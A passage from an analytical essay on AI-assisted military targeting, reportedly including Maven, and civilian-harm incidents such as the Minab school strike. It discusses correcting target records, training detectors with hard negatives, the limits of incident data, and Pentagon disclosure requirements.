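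The pace is also poorly documented. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets attacked in 96 hours, whereas Völkerrechtsblog gives nearly 2,000 for the first four days, the same length of time. The Decoder reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare a record with a recent image, checking 1,000 records takes 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight-hour shifts. A large military could find those people, but only if it had kept and trained them. EconoTimes, again citing Bloomberg, reports that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school site before the strike, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

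Maven's logs would settle much of this. They should show when the school was added to the list, what the software displayed about the age of its record and how long anyone looked at it. Either explanation supports blocking the software from recommending a site with an overdue record until someone has checked a current image. An alert would be a weaker safeguard because a hurried commander could dismiss it. Blocking would make the list much shorter at the start of a war, given how few Iranian records were in good order.

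### Misidentification in more than 2,000 incidents

The largest body of evidence on causes comes from Larry Lewis, an American researcher on civilian harm, who analysed more than 2,000 incidents. Crootof quotes the finding that misidentification caused half of the civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan, which were only some of those Lewis studied.

Hard negatives could have prevented at most half of those incidents, and probably far fewer, because people did most of the identifying in that war. Misidentification means only that an attacker took civilians for a lawful target, which can happen for quite different reasons. Kabul and Kunduz both fit that description, although neither inquiry attributed the error to a recognition model. Many of the errors also concerned people and what they were doing, while a barracks detector detects only buildings.

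The same research found that as special operations missions harmed civilians less often, more of them succeeded. This is evidence that protecting civilians does not always reduce military effectiveness. It does not show that raising a detector's threshold has no drawback. Better intelligence could have improved both figures at once, but raising a threshold always risks missing targets.

### Returning an error to the data

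A confirmed mistake is useful to developers only if it reaches the right dataset in the right form. For a site like the school in Minab, the work would go as follows:

1. Save the original images, the database entry, the model version, its scores and what the operator saw, before anyone updates them.
2. Correct the entry in every database that holds a copy, with the dates between which each use applied. Then search for other entries with the same source or of the same age.
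3. Match the corrected label to dated images, so that only photographs from the site's time as a naval base stay positives.
4. Run the current detector on the later photographs. If it flags the school, add the school as a hard negative. If it does not, keep the images for testing future versions.
5. Collect other schools and clinics on former military land. Train on some of them and keep the rest for testing.
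6. Retrain, measure errors on every protected class and check whether the change is large enough to require a new legal review.

Correcting the database comes before retraining because it protects people immediately. In Minab, according to the Los Angeles Times, the correction existed for almost seven years without reaching the database. The search should also cover the clinic in the complex, whose record may have had the same fault.

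If nobody corrects the record, the school could become a positive example, because developers may collect past strikes as confirmed targets. Developers therefore should not count a strike as a positive until someone has checked what was there.

That check is normally part of battle damage assessment, the military's review of what a strike hit. Cohen's sources said that the first two stages were complete within a week and pointed to American responsibility. By early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which DIA analysts usually examine all the available images and intelligence. Central Command had also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews. A US official said that the separate inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the failures went back years and needed longer study. Either way, the people who maintain target records could not use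 those lessons while the war continued.

Errors about behaviour need a different kind of label. A clip from Kabul should be labelled "man loads containers into white car", with "water" added once investigators have confirmed it. A model would learn nothing about what made the scene ordinary from the label "false bomb alert". A wrong coordinate or a missing message should not enter the image dataset. Adding pictures of the Kunduz hospital would not address the cause of that strike, which could recur even with a perfect detector.

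### Why a few incidents are a poor sample

Mistaken strikes are rare compared with the errors a detector makes, and before anyone can study one, someone has to act on the error, notice the harm, investigate it and admit it. If an analyst removes a wrongly flagged hospital from the target list, the detector has made the same mistake, but there is no incident to study. Official totals also have gaps. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's count for 2025 left out everyone killed in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

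Four strikes cannot show how common each cause is. Even if they were a random sample, and investigators proved that no recognition model caused any of them, the true share of strikes caused by recognition models could still be as high as 53 per cent. The sample is also not random, because these strikes became well known after many people died and journalists or aid organisations could document what happened. The Kunduz and Kabul strikes also predate the reported use of AI to propose large numbers of targets, first in Gaza and then in Iran.

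A dataset built only from incidents would also be skewed. Developers might correct errors involving schools on former naval bases and overlook clinics in ordinary houses, where the next error could occur. They also couldn't calculate an error rate from a list of incidents, because it omits the sites that the system examined and left alone.

Rejected proposals are a much better source of hard negatives. In the invented coastal review, the supplier's detector flagged about 400 civilian buildings in each search. If analysts record the reason for every rejection, one search gives developers far more hard negatives than a decade of public inquiries, and nobody has to die for them to be found. These records are also biased, because they contain only the errors that analysts caught. Developers therefore also need data from incidents, which includes errors that everyone missed.

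### What mandatory disclosure would add

Just Security proposes that Congress use the annual defence legislation to make the Pentagon disclose whether targeting algorithms are implicated in civilian harm, and if so, which ones and when. The requirement would also cover software that only informs human decisions and does not carry out attacks, which is how Maven has been described so far.

The Minab school strike shows that the present system lets officials choose when to publish an inquiry's findings. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that there was still no final accounting after 120 days, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Central Command had received them in April. EconoTimes reported on 23 October that the inquiry was still unpublished and, citing Bloomberg, that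 officials planned to hold it until after the midterm elections.

Naming the algorithm would help, but it would not establish what caused a strike. If outsiders learned that Maven was "implicated" in Minab, they still would not know whether it had misread an image, copied an old label or only displayed a target that people had chosen. A useful disclosure would include what the software did, its version, the age of the underlying record, any warnings the software displayed and whether anyone checked a recent image. To give a rate, the Pentagon would also have to publish how many targets the system proposed in the same period and how many of them were rejected by analysts.

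The main objection is secrecy. After the Kabul strike, the inspector general kept the full report classified and declined to discuss sources and methods. An enemy who knew a detector's threshold or blind spots could hide from it, so those details may have to go to a closed committee or a cleared reviewer. The age of a database entry reveals much less, particularly after the site has been destroyed. About two dozen Democratic senators made a similar distinction when they asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong at Minab and what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a repeat.

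Crootof also favours a system for compensating civilians harmed by accidents, whether or not anyone committed a crime. It would give armed forces a financial reason to find recurring errors, and claims might reveal incidents that official counts had missed. Neither compensation nor disclosure corrects a dataset by itself. The law would also have to require that the people who maintain the target records and training data learn the cause of each incident within a fixed time, and that someone be responsible for confirming the correction.
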